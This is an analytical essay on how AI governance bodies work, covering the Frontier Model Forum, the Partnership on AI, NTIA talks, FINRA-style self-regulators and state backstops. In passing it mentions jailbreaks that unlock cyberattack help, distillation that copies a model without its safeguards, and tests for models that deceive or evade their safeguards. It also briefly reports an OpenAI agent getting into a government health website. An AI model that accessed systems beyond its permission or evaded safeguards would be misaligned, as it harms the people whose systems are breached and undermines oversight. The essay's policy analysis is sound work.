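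This demand was not extreme. Illinois and Texas already required consent, which gave about one in eight Americans a legal right to it, according to a researcher quoted by The Intercept (2015). Alvaro Bedoya, who ran a privacy centre at Georgetown University and was one of the nine, said that most leading companies already left facial recognition off until customers turned it on. In CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*, he blamed the trade associations for taking a weaker position than the companies they represented. One possible reason, based on the five-party model, is that an association that avoids offending any of its members may defend the laxest member's position, even when its largest members would accept stricter rules.

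Industry participants saw the talks differently. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, an e-commerce trade group, told CIO that they had made a lot of progress and were almost ready to start writing. He pointed out that every standard under discussion would limit business in some way. According to EFF, another industry participant predicted that the remaining members could agree on transparency, notice, data security and control over sharing.

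The talks continued, and in June 2016 the remaining participants agreed on a text that covers all four subjects but does not require consent. NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use* says that companies "are encouraged to" publish their policies and to consider whether enrolment is voluntary or involuntary. When a company uses the technology to identify people, the document encourages it to give them control only over the sharing of their facial data with unaffiliated third parties that do not already have it. Companies "should" take reasonable security measures. The document resolves the question of fraud and theft by excluding security uses, and leaves companies to decide how to apply the rest.

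NetChoice and other trade groups praised the result in Next TV's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices*. The critics replied in a joint statement, reproduced in U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016). They noted that the text encourages companies to disclose any way for people to review, correct or delete their facial data, but does not encourage them to offer one.

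The model explains how companies could keep a consent rule out of the text by refusing to agree to it, since NTIA had no power to overrule them. It does not explain why the privacy groups left. Party 9 prefers a standard of 2 to a standard of 1, so it should stay and accept even a small improvement. The model leaves out the resources that taking part requires, and EFF said the talks were no longer an effective use of its resources. It also leaves out that a privacy group that signs a weak code may make it harder to persuade Congress that the country needs a law.

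The case also doesn't show that the need for agreement was the main problem. John Simpson, one of the nine, argued in Consumer Watchdog's *Privacy Advocates Quit Commerce Department Facial Recognition Talks* that the White House had planned the talks to work alongside a basic privacy law, which Congress never passed. Companies therefore lost nothing if the talks failed. The law professor Margot Kaminski similarly argues in *When the Default Is No Penalty* (2016) that NTIA struggled to get industry to contribute because there was so little federal privacy law and enforcement behind the talks.

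Suppose that in the five-party model, failure to agree would bring in a law at 10 instead of leaving the standard at 1. Party 9 would then accept only a standard above 8, and the other four would accept one to avoid the law. The unanimity rule, which could not produce a standard of 3 before, would now produce one between 8 and 10. A low standard may therefore result more from what happens without an agreement than from the veto.

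### Access Now's resignation

The digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020, after about a year as a member. In its published resignation letter, Access Now said that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking. It had not found that the Partnership changed companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also complained that members' radically different views had led to publications of little use to its own work.

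Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. It also favoured human rights impact assessments and firm limits on what companies could build. It rejected approaches based on ethics or on managing risk. In its letter, Access Now concluded that the Partnership's work could never match these positions.

The Partnership on AI's members were divided over facial recognition. The ACLU, Amnesty International and EFF had led or supported campaigns for bans, while Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of the technology, according to VentureBeat (2020). In June 2020, during mass protests, both companies temporarily stopped selling it to American police. The Partnership took no position on whether anyone should use it.

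Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that it did work closely with companies to change their behaviour, but that consensus among such different members took time. The Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. As an example of progress, she cited Facebook, Microsoft and others taking part in a challenge to detect deepfakes. She said that the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency had also influenced companies, but she declined to name them, so the claim cannot be checked. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most impact and was not always the best organisation to take a stance.

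Access Now's experience fits the model less well than the NTIA talks do. In the model, the parties can settle somewhere along a scale, but a ban has no obvious midpoint for an organisation that thinks the technology is incompatible with human rights. It is also unclear whether a veto stopped the ban. The Partnership's governance page gives no voting rule. More than half its members were non-profits, but nobody knows how many of them would have voted for a ban. The staff may instead have avoided a subject that divided the membership.

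Defenders of the Partnership can fairly reply that a disagreement over a ban does not show that members diluted its other guidance. Access Now had welcomed the Partnership's paper on facial recognition terms earlier that year. The Partnership also took a firm position against using algorithms to assess the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial. This may have been easier because its large technology members had less money at stake, but it still counts against the claim that consensus always produces bland positions.

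To show that a veto diluted an agreement, critics would need an early draft stricter than the final version and evidence that a particular member's objection caused the change. The NTIA published several drafts of its recommendations, so critics could at least start by comparing them. The Partnership is harder to check because it rarely says which members contributed to a policy paper, according to VentureBeat.

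### Why companies' threats to leave carry more weight

Civil society groups often have a say in these bodies but no effective veto, because the body can carry on without them. When the privacy groups walked out, NTIA said that it was disappointed and that several others wanted to continue. It later recorded that "a group of stakeholders came to consensus". The Partnership still had more than 100 members when Access Now left.

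Large companies have the practical veto that civil society lacks, because they are the ones that have to follow the standards. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, faced this problem with Do Not Track, a proposed signal that would tell websites not to track a user. *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* (Tene and Hughes, 2014), which draws on interviews with participants in the negotiations, found that the effort was constantly at risk of becoming irrelevant because industry might not adopt the result. After more than two years, the group had not defined "tracking".

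Civil society groups can take away a body's claim to speak for everyone by leaving. Bedoya said that without consumer groups the NTIA talks would no longer be a multistakeholder process, only an "industry" one. The threat to leave works best when someone outside, such as a legislature or a large customer, cares who endorsed the text. It is hard to use twice, because a group that leaves gives up its chance to object to the next draft, and the remaining members may find it easier to agree without it.

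A body can give its critics more power by writing a veto into its rules. The Global Network Initiative does this through voting by group, although this protects companies in the same way.

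## The case for consortia of developers alone

If every extra party can block or weaken a proposal, one remedy is to have fewer parties. Supporters of industry consortia argue that a handful of frontier developers can share secrets, agree quickly, and write practices that fit the systems they run, which a broad body can't do. The Frontier Model Forum is the main test of this view.

### Secrecy, speed and expertise

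Suppose an engineer discovers a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a cyberattack. The same jailbreak may work on other companies' models, so their engineers need the exact wording, but an attacker would want it too. Sending it to the 100 or so partners of a body like the Partnership on AI would make a leak much more likely, and most of those partners have no model to fix.

Companies also have their own reasons to withhold information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that sharing depends heavily on trust, and that its value falls quickly if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. A consortium's members are each other's closest competitors, so it can't remove the last of these fears and can only manage it with a contract.

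The argument from speed is that six companies in the same business should agree sooner than a hundred organisations with different aims. No member of the Forum wants to ban its own products, so the members' positions are probably closer together than those in the Partnership. But the Forum launched in July 2023, and its members took 20 months to sign an agreement to share information. By comparison, the NTIA talks on facial recognition had lasted 16 months when the privacy groups walked out. The information-sharing agreement needed more legal work than a code of conduct because it lets competitors exchange secrets. The Forum's experts and lawyers spent about a year on its scope and legal protections, and sharing may be fast now that they have finished.

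The argument from expertise is that the people who build a system know which controls will work on it. In *The AI Security Landscape*, written testimony to a US House subcommittee, the Forum's executive director gives the example of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own (Meserole, 2026). An agent's security depends on the model, the software built around it, the computing environment and the outside tools the agent can use. The model and its surrounding software can fail in unpredictable ways, but developers can put fixed limits on the environment and the tools. An outsider who did not know this might demand a guarantee about the model that nobody can give, and overlook a simple restriction on the agent's tools.

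The same knowledge lets developers decide what counts as practical, and they save money if the requirements are modest. When a developer says a 30-day outside test would be unworkable, a campaigner may not know enough to disagree. A rival that already runs such a test would know enough, but it might stay quiet so that it remains free to drop the test later.

### How the Forum is set up

At its launch, the Forum sought members that developed and deployed frontier models, were dedicated to safety, and were willing to join common projects and share research and information, according to Campus Technology (2023). It falls under section 501(c)(6), the American tax category for business leagues such as trade associations and chambers of commerce. Unlike a charity, such a body may exist to promote an industry's common interests. The Forum says it provides public benefits and does not lobby.

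The line between informing and lobbying is not always clear. The Frontier Model Forum lists several responses it has made to government requests for comment, including one on the US AI Action Plan in March 2025. Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policies, but then recommended that policymakers strengthen existing information channels instead of creating new ones, and that they clarify what companies can share under competition law. Both ideas may be sensible, but they would also suit the Forum's members.

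To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must be able to develop a frontier model or deploy one at scale. The Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Its membership criteria also require a company to publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, publish guidelines for dealing with those risks, and show that it supports outside evaluations and independent research. The criteria mention workshops and funding but, unlike the 2023 call for members, do not mention sharing information.

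These conditions make agreement easier by excluding any company that denies the risks, but they may also exclude the companies that most need to change. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that no start-ups or smaller companies belong to the Forum, but it does not say whether any applied.

Judging by the titles in the Frontier Model Forum's annual report, four of the six board members work in policy or public affairs, and another is Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. The board members can speak for their companies to governments, but their titles do not show whether they can delay a product. Technical staff do much of their work in expert groups, such as one on biological risks that also includes specialists from outside the member companies.

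The Forum has not published its bylaws, so outsiders can't tell how the board decides when members disagree. Tax data reproduced by Siviq, a website that profiles non-profits, show that the Forum has a single class of voting members, so it has no gold and silver tiers like those of the Linux Foundation. The data do not give a voting threshold. They also show that the Forum spent about $1 million in 2024, roughly half its income.

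If decisions must be unanimous, excluding civil society leaves in place the veto that critics complain about most and removes the members most likely to argue for a stricter standard.

The obvious objection is that the companies are governing themselves. The Forum's best reply is that outsiders join its expert groups, comment on its drafts and receive research grants. The AI Safety Fund is a $12 million programme paid for by the four founding companies and several philanthropies. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round, and in November 2025 the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to another 11. The programme supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help solve practical problems in virus research.

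A test like that can reveal something unwelcome about a member's model, so the grants give outsiders some influence. However, the Forum has managed the fund directly since June 2025, when the Meridian Institute, which used to run it, announced its own closure. Outside researchers may be reluctant to offend a funder whose board consists entirely of AI companies, though there is no evidence that this has happened.

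### What members share and on what terms

Before the agreement, the Forum tried sharing information on a small scale. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious users, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. On 28 March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed a formal information-sharing agreement (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). Meserole calls this a "side agreement", which suggests it is separate from the terms of membership.

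The agreement covers three categories of information.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that could make a model unsafe or insecure | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Likely attackers, methods of attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, acting autonomously |

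Suppose that Arden, the invented developer from the earlier example, belongs to the Forum and finds a new jailbreak. Arden first confirms that the jailbreak falls into one of the categories. Sharing is voluntary, so Arden then decides whether to report it. If Arden does, the information goes confidentially to other members through a system that the Forum designed to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. Governments, universities and AI companies outside the Forum receive nothing through this channel.

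The members that receive the jailbreak may use it only for nine listed purposes, including detecting threats, evaluating models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. A rival could generate training examples from Arden's jailbreak to teach its own model to refuse similar requests, but not to make that model a better programmer. Nothing the Forum has published requires the rival to act on the warning, even if its own model has the same weakness.

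The text of the agreement is not public, so outsiders do not know whether every member receives every item, or whether a company that shares nothing still receives what the others share. If it does, each company would be tempted to take more than it gives. The penalty, if any, for misusing a rival's information is also unknown.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, says that members had shared the kinds of information covered by their agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May the Forum added that the shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements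 across member firms".

These claims may well be true, but outsiders cannot check them. Neither document gives the number of warnings, the number of members that sent one, or an example of a flaw that a company fixed as a result. Other sources cannot easily fill this gap, because developers disclose little voluntarily. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third annual scoring of what AI developers disclose, found that their transparency had declined. The index added indicators and companies that year, so some of the decline may reflect those changes.

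The Forum can reasonably argue that publishing some information, such as a working jailbreak, would be dangerous. In March 2025 it proposed three levels of disclosure for tests of biological risk: some results for the public, some for trusted experts only, and some that companies should keep private. But the Forum could publish a count of the jailbreaks its members have shared, which would not help an attacker. The Global Network Initiative publishes a count of the cases in its confidential assessments.

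For now, the agreement is also narrower than the Forum's original purpose of sharing information among companies, governments and civil society. The Forum plans to start with other frontier developers and to explore sharing with governments. It warns, though, that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to a legal duty to report, so it wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from formal incident reports to an authority. The worry is reasonable, since a company might stop discussing near misses if each one started an official inquiry. But it only justifies protecting these voluntary discussions, and a government could still require a company to report a serious incident that it had already discussed with its rivals.

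### The cooperation on model copying

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher". Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation is adversarial when someone uses it to copy another company's model without permission, and the three companies were particularly worried about Chinese competitors. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026). Most of what is known about the arrangement therefore comes from unnamed sources.

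There is a safety argument for this cooperation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* explains that a student model can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole adds that if the copier releases the student openly, anyone can use those abilities for harm. Just Security reports that he also told Congress that distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

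The commercial argument is equally clear. US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars in profit each year, according to a person who described the findings to Bloomberg. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a national security research institute, notes that many leading Chinese models are cheaper than their Western competitors or free to run. The companies prefer to describe distillation as theft, a common assumption that LawAI questions.

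The two motives would lead to different behaviour if a competitor copied a model together with all its safeguards. The original developer would still lose customers, but much of the safety problem would disappear. Nobody has copied a model this carefully, so the companies' behaviour so far fits either motive. The motives also overlap outside the Forum. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies have warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that developers of closed models stand to benefit if these face more scrutiny.

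The cooperation also seems to have been limited. Meserole told Congress that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it", because of antitrust concerns. It is unclear whether they exchanged this information under the agreement of March 2025. Copying could count as a "threat" if it involves unauthorised access, but recipients could then use the information only for safety and security, not to protect their sales.

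The episode shows that fierce competitors can exchange sensitive information when each expects to gain, but it is much weaker evidence that they would accept a rule that costs them money. With the 30-day test, each company would do best if its rivals waited and it did not. Sharing jailbreaks is somewhere between the two, because a company that warns a rival helps the rival fix its product, but a serious attack using any company's model could bring new laws for all of them.

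### Published practices and duties on members

Besides sharing information in private, the Frontier Model Forum publishes many descriptions of good practice. In July 2024 it described how members approached basic security. In May 2025 it reported an emerging industry consensus on when a model's biological abilities should lead to more testing or stronger safeguards. Its technical reports cover subjects such as capability assessments, which test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. On its home page, the Forum calls its report on these assessments "a snapshot of current practices".

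Members can agree fairly easily on a description of their current practices because none of them has to change anything. The description is still useful, particularly to a new company that has never tested a model for dangerous abilities. But describing what six developers do cannot show whether they do enough. If all six tested their models too late, a company that followed an accurate description of their practices would also test too late.

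The jailbreak framework is more ambitious. It scores a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Frontier Model Forum plans to check whether different assessors give similar ratings. If they do, a company will find it harder to dismiss a serious jailbreak as minor, even though the company never promised to use the framework. This is probably the best argument that a descriptive document can change companies' behaviour without binding them.

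Descriptions can also become the basis for formal standards. In his testimony, Meserole mentions a project on managing the unique risks of frontier AI at INCITS, an American committee for information technology standards, and says that the Forum contributes to standards work in general. A text that goes through such a committee has to satisfy people other than the six members.

The Forum imposes far fewer duties. Its membership conditions cover funding, participation, published guidelines on risk and a safety review that could delay a release, though a company can meet the last condition without ever delaying one. The information-sharing agreement adds a more specific duty to use other members' information only for the listed purposes. The Forum's published terms do not require members to run any particular test, warn the others about a flaw, or hold back a dangerous model.

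The Forum has not published any sanction for a member that breaks these conditions either, though its bylaws may contain one. Its writing on information sharing suggests the defence that voluntary exchange depends on trust, which the threat of punishment would damage, so compulsory duties should come from laws or formal agreements with an authority. This division of work is sensible if a government has such rules and enforces them. Otherwise, no one is responsible for making developers follow the practices the Forum describes. Three of the Forum's founders are now planning the separate Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which may mean they do not expect the Forum to do this job.

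## The case for a self-regulator that can give orders

No voting rule can make an unwilling member comply, so some AI executives and policy researchers think someone must be able to order a developer to run a test or delay a release. They would give this power to a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry, usually under a government supervisor.

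Proponents of a self-regulator that can give orders model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. Most of FINRA's power over brokers comes from federal law, so it is weaker evidence that an industry can govern itself than it appears.

### How FINRA makes brokers obey

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 bars most brokers from trading unless they belong to a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only one for the general brokerage business. A firm can avoid joining if it trades only on an exchange where it is a member, but a broker that serves the public has little choice in practice.

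Suppose a firm is pushing risky investments on retired customers. FINRA's rules oblige members and their employees to hand over emails and accounts when its staff demand them, though FINRA has no subpoena power over outsiders. If the records support the complaint, a hearing panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal to a higher panel within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, and finally to a federal appeals court. The Act requires FINRA to have such penalties and a fair procedure for imposing them.

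The threat of expulsion makes the lesser penalties work. In *Fiero v. FINRA* (2011), a federal appeals court held that FINRA could not sue to collect a fine. Brokers who want to stay in business pay anyway, because FINRA can expel those who don't.

The same logic would apply to an AI body. A voluntary body cannot make a member lose more than its membership is worth, unless the member has signed a contract that outlasts its membership. Suppose that Arden, the invented developer, would lose $200 million by waiting 30 days for an outside test, and that a voluntary body threatens to fine it $300 million for refusing. If membership is worth only $50 million to Arden, it will resign and release the model. But if the law bars non-members from selling in the United States, where Arden earns $10 billion a year, resigning costs far more than waiting.

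In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), another federal appeals court found that even FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution limits how much government power a private body may exercise without supervision. An American AI body that could shut a company out of the market would probably face a similar legal challenge.

The SEC must also approve most FINRA rules before they take effect. It can change FINRA's rules itself and suspend or revoke FINRA's registration. Brokers who block a new rule therefore can't count on keeping the old one. In the five-party example, Party 2's veto was powerful because the standard stayed at 1 when talks failed. A supervisor with the SEC's powers could change the standard even then.

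Public governors outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article by three fellows, two of whom advised federal agencies on AI. FINRA's own by-laws require this majority, while the Act requires only fair representation of members and at least one director from outside the industry to represent investors and the companies that issue securities. Even with a public majority, the board could lose its independence through what the article calls "composition drift", in which public governors acquire conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses sight of the public's priorities.

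### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) described it as a watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and now chairs DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

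In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggests that the United States set up a standards body under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the money, which he thinks the body needs to attract good technical staff and pay for large-scale tests. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, but he does not say how many seats they would have or who would appoint them.

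The body would first choose a set of benchmarks and a score on each. A model that reached those scores would count as "Frontier-class", wherever its developer was based and whether or not the developer released it openly. Models below the threshold would be exempt, which should spare most start-ups and universities.

During the pre-release review, which could last up to 30 days, testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with tests related to national security. After release, the developer would work with the body to fix critical vulnerabilities.

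Hassabis expects the body to update its tests about every quarter at first. It would initially consult the developers when writing them, but should eventually create its own tests and keep them secret. A developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them without making it safer.

Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This second stage would work like compulsory membership in brokerage, but Hassabis does not say which law would create it or who would decide that the tests were effective enough. During the voluntary stage, the body would depend on money and models from the companies that would later have to pass the tests, and any company that wanted to avoid binding rules would have a reason to keep finding fault with them.

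He also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown in AI development if the danger becomes serious enough. FINRA punishes individual firms that break its rules, but it does not tell the brokerage industry to grow more slowly. This power would therefore need a separate legal basis, particularly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to slow development.

### The White House draft

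In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a similar idea, an independent regulator that would vet AI models with input from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations article adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan, which the White House was reviewing within days of Hassabis's essay.

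Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled. Two accounts give different reasons, both based on reporting by The Information, a technology news site that cited unnamed sources. Stan writes that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. Li (李), in the Chinese-language summary *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both accounts could be true, since opposition from such prominent executives may have reduced support for the order among officials.

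Li reports that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved. With American brokers, the government acted first. Congress authorised registered securities associations in 1938, and FINRA's predecessor registered as one the following year.

The executive order could not have created a full equivalent of FINRA, because an order of this kind directs federal agencies. Only Congress could have made it illegal to sell a frontier model without belonging to a private body.

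### Where the FINRA model does not fit AI

The Council on Foreign Relations article supports a body inspired by FINRA but identifies five problems its designers would have to solve: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

On independence, the article compares industry funding to the credit-rating system before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, so an agency that gave harsh ratings risked losing customers. The article proposes separating three functions from the start: defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, building shared testing tools, and running the evaluations. Only money from outside the industry would pay for the definitions. AI companies could pay for the tools through an engineering body such as MLCommons.

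This is stricter than Hassabis's plan but partly compatible with it. Large-scale testing needs expensive computing power, while writing a definition mostly needs people, so industry could still cover much of the total cost without paying anyone to decide what counts as safe. But someone would have to find neutral funding for the definition work and keep providing it when industry or the government objected to the definitions.

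Access is at least as important as funding. Outside evaluators now test Arden's models at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement that covers one release at a time. If Arden dislikes a finding, it can decline to invite the evaluator back, so even a formally independent evaluator has a reason to avoid upsetting the company. A FINRA-style body would need a right of access that did not depend on its previous findings.

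An AI self-regulator's findings could be national security secrets, a problem FINRA has never faced. It might discover exactly how a model could help someone build a weapon, and it would hold unreleased models from every major developer, which would make it an obvious target for spies. Too much secrecy could turn it into an arm of the intelligence agencies without their usual safeguards, but if it avoids sensitive subjects, it could miss a dangerous ability that an adversary then finds first.

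Measurement is probably the hardest problem for a body that wants to give orders. Brokers can argue about a rule's meaning, but an investigator can at least compare their records with a written rule. Tests for dangerous abilities are much less settled. Models outgrow benchmarks, evaluators often leave out the uncertainty in their results, and a certificate can go out of date when the developer changes the model. Suppose a body forbids release at a danger score of 50 or higher, and Arden's model scores 52 on a test with a margin of error of five points. The evidence doesn't clearly support either release or delay, yet an order to delay could cost Arden hundreds of millions of dollars. An advisory body could just publish the score with its margin of error, but a self-regulator would have to decide whether to allow the release and defend that decision on appeal.

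Other governments and the public might not accept a self-regulator's authority. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, American allies would probably be reluctant to let a body funded by American companies set international standards. Britain already wants to use its G20 presidency to form a regulatory coalition, according to The National, and Australia intends to create its own regulator. The Council article also says the public would probably not trust a body that tested for the dangers companies and security agencies fear but ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.

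### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began discussing their own AI safety standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called in September 2026 for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or in early 2027.

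OpenAI has confirmed the joint work, but the details come from unnamed sources cited by The Information. An aggregator's report that the body formally launched in early October remains unconfirmed, so its status in early December 2026 is unclear.

Li lists four functions under discussion. The body would support third-party tests before a model's deployment, set rules for how companies report safety and security incidents, specify what companies must do to honour their earlier voluntary commitments, and certify independent auditors. Certification could make it harder for a company to pass off an unqualified firm's work as an audit. The White House accord, a separate voluntary agreement, will create some demand for auditors because its signatories agreed to hire an external one by 31 December 2026, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

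The working group has not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some of this testing. Some members think the Center has too few resources and want to add more tests, but nobody has settled how the authority and the Center would divide the work.

The people under discussion for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser include former officials from both Republican and Democratic administrations. Li mentions Sriram Krishnan, who advised Donald Trump on AI policy, Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Joe Biden, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who runs the AI evaluation non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's Center and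 sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached some of these people, and some may no longer be under consideration. Christiano's two positions illustrate a practical difficulty, since the people who know most about testing frontier models often have ties to the companies that build them.

The authority's scope is also unsettled. It would write the criteria for which models need an evaluation. Li reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round, although the standards could apply to them later if their models reached the threshold. The rules for joining are undecided, and Stan notes that nobody has set out any enforcement powers.

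| Power | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Compelling firms to join | Federal law makes membership a practical necessity | Membership rules undecided; no law requires anyone to join |
| Making rules | FINRA writes them; by law the SEC must approve most of them and can change them | The authority would write standards without government oversight |
| Obtaining information | FINRA's own rules, which the SEC approved, oblige members to hand over records | Plans for incident reporting, but no reported power to demand records or models |
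| Punishing members | Fines, suspension and expulsion, as the law requires | No powers set out |
| Balancing the board | FINRA's by-laws give public governors a majority | Leadership candidates under discussion; no reported rule on board seats |
| Hearing appeals | The law allows appeals to the SEC and then to a federal court | No reported procedure |

The companies could fill several of these gaps themselves by giving outsiders most of the board seats, signing contracts that guarantee access to models, and setting up an independent appeals panel. But they can't make a rival join or create a supervisor with the power to overrule them. Without mandatory membership and such a supervisor, the authority would be less like FINRA than like the Frontier Model Forum with stronger rules.

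### What a public backstop could supply

A public backstop is a law or agency that acts if the voluntary body fails. It could require developers to accept a test, give inspectors access, punish a refusal, or replace a standard that is too weak. Recent state legislation shows how a government can do only some of these things and leave much of the technical work to private bodies.

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a summary of frontier AI laws. A developer could not escape these audits by resigning from a standards body. The planned authority could help by certifying auditors, so that the industry supplied qualified people to carry out the audits the state required.

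Audits are a limited backstop. An audit checks whether a company followed the rules that apply to it, so a company can pass under weak rules and still release a dangerous model. An annual audit may also come months after a release, and developers' first audits are more than a year away.

An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and withdraw approval from a body that did not follow its own plan for reducing risk. A developer whose model was certified could have used the certificate as a defence if someone sued over an injury or damage to property. Legislators have since amended the bill, but this version shows how a state can strengthen a private body without forcing anyone to join it.

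Suppose Arden expects lawsuits over its next model to cost $500 million, and a certificate would cut that to $100 million. Arden would then accept tests and delays that cost up to $400 million. The legal protection works like a valuable membership benefit, and the attorney general does part of the SEC's job by deciding which private bodies can offer it.

Competition for customers is a danger when the certifiers are private bodies. If Arden can choose between a strict certifier and a lenient one, and both certificates provide the same defence in court, it will probably choose the lenient one. People harmed by its model would then find it harder to win compensation because Arden had passed a weak test. The design therefore depends on an attorney general who monitors certifiers and is willing to withdraw approval from one that is too lenient. FINRA's members have no such choice, because FINRA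 has no real competitor.

Other proposals would give governments more direct power. In November 2026, a report commissioned by California's governor recommended that the state be able to order emergency shutdowns and limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human help. The state's proposals also include independent monitors inside AI companies. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, plans to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January. A shutdown order could stop a developer that had never joined any voluntary body, but California cannot yet issue one.

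Australia's government plans to go further, with a new regulator to enforce security controls, independent evaluations and rapid incident reporting, and "significant penalties" for companies that do not comply, according to a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government announced the plan alongside a review of an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website. The announcement included no draft legislation and no definition of which companies the rules would cover.

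In the United States, Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring AI companies to hold a public charter to operate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more and renew the approval every ten years. Smaller companies would need a charter from a new federal authority. Like FINRA membership, a charter would be something a company needs to stay in business, but the government would control it directly. The proposal is a framework and not yet a bill. Several bipartisan federal bills would require audits or tests before deployment, but Tam notes that none has become law.

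### Capture, exclusion and the displacement of law

Critics of self-regulation worry most about capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery if staff come from a handful of companies, hope to return to them, and think the tests those companies already run are the natural ones to require. The planned authority looks especially exposed because three of the companies it would regulate are designing it and helping to choose its leaders.

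Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, argues from the history of financial regulation that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Congress gave the SEC power over FINRA's rules, penalties and continued registration, which supports his argument. People who cite FINRA as a success are therefore citing a private body that works with a public agency.

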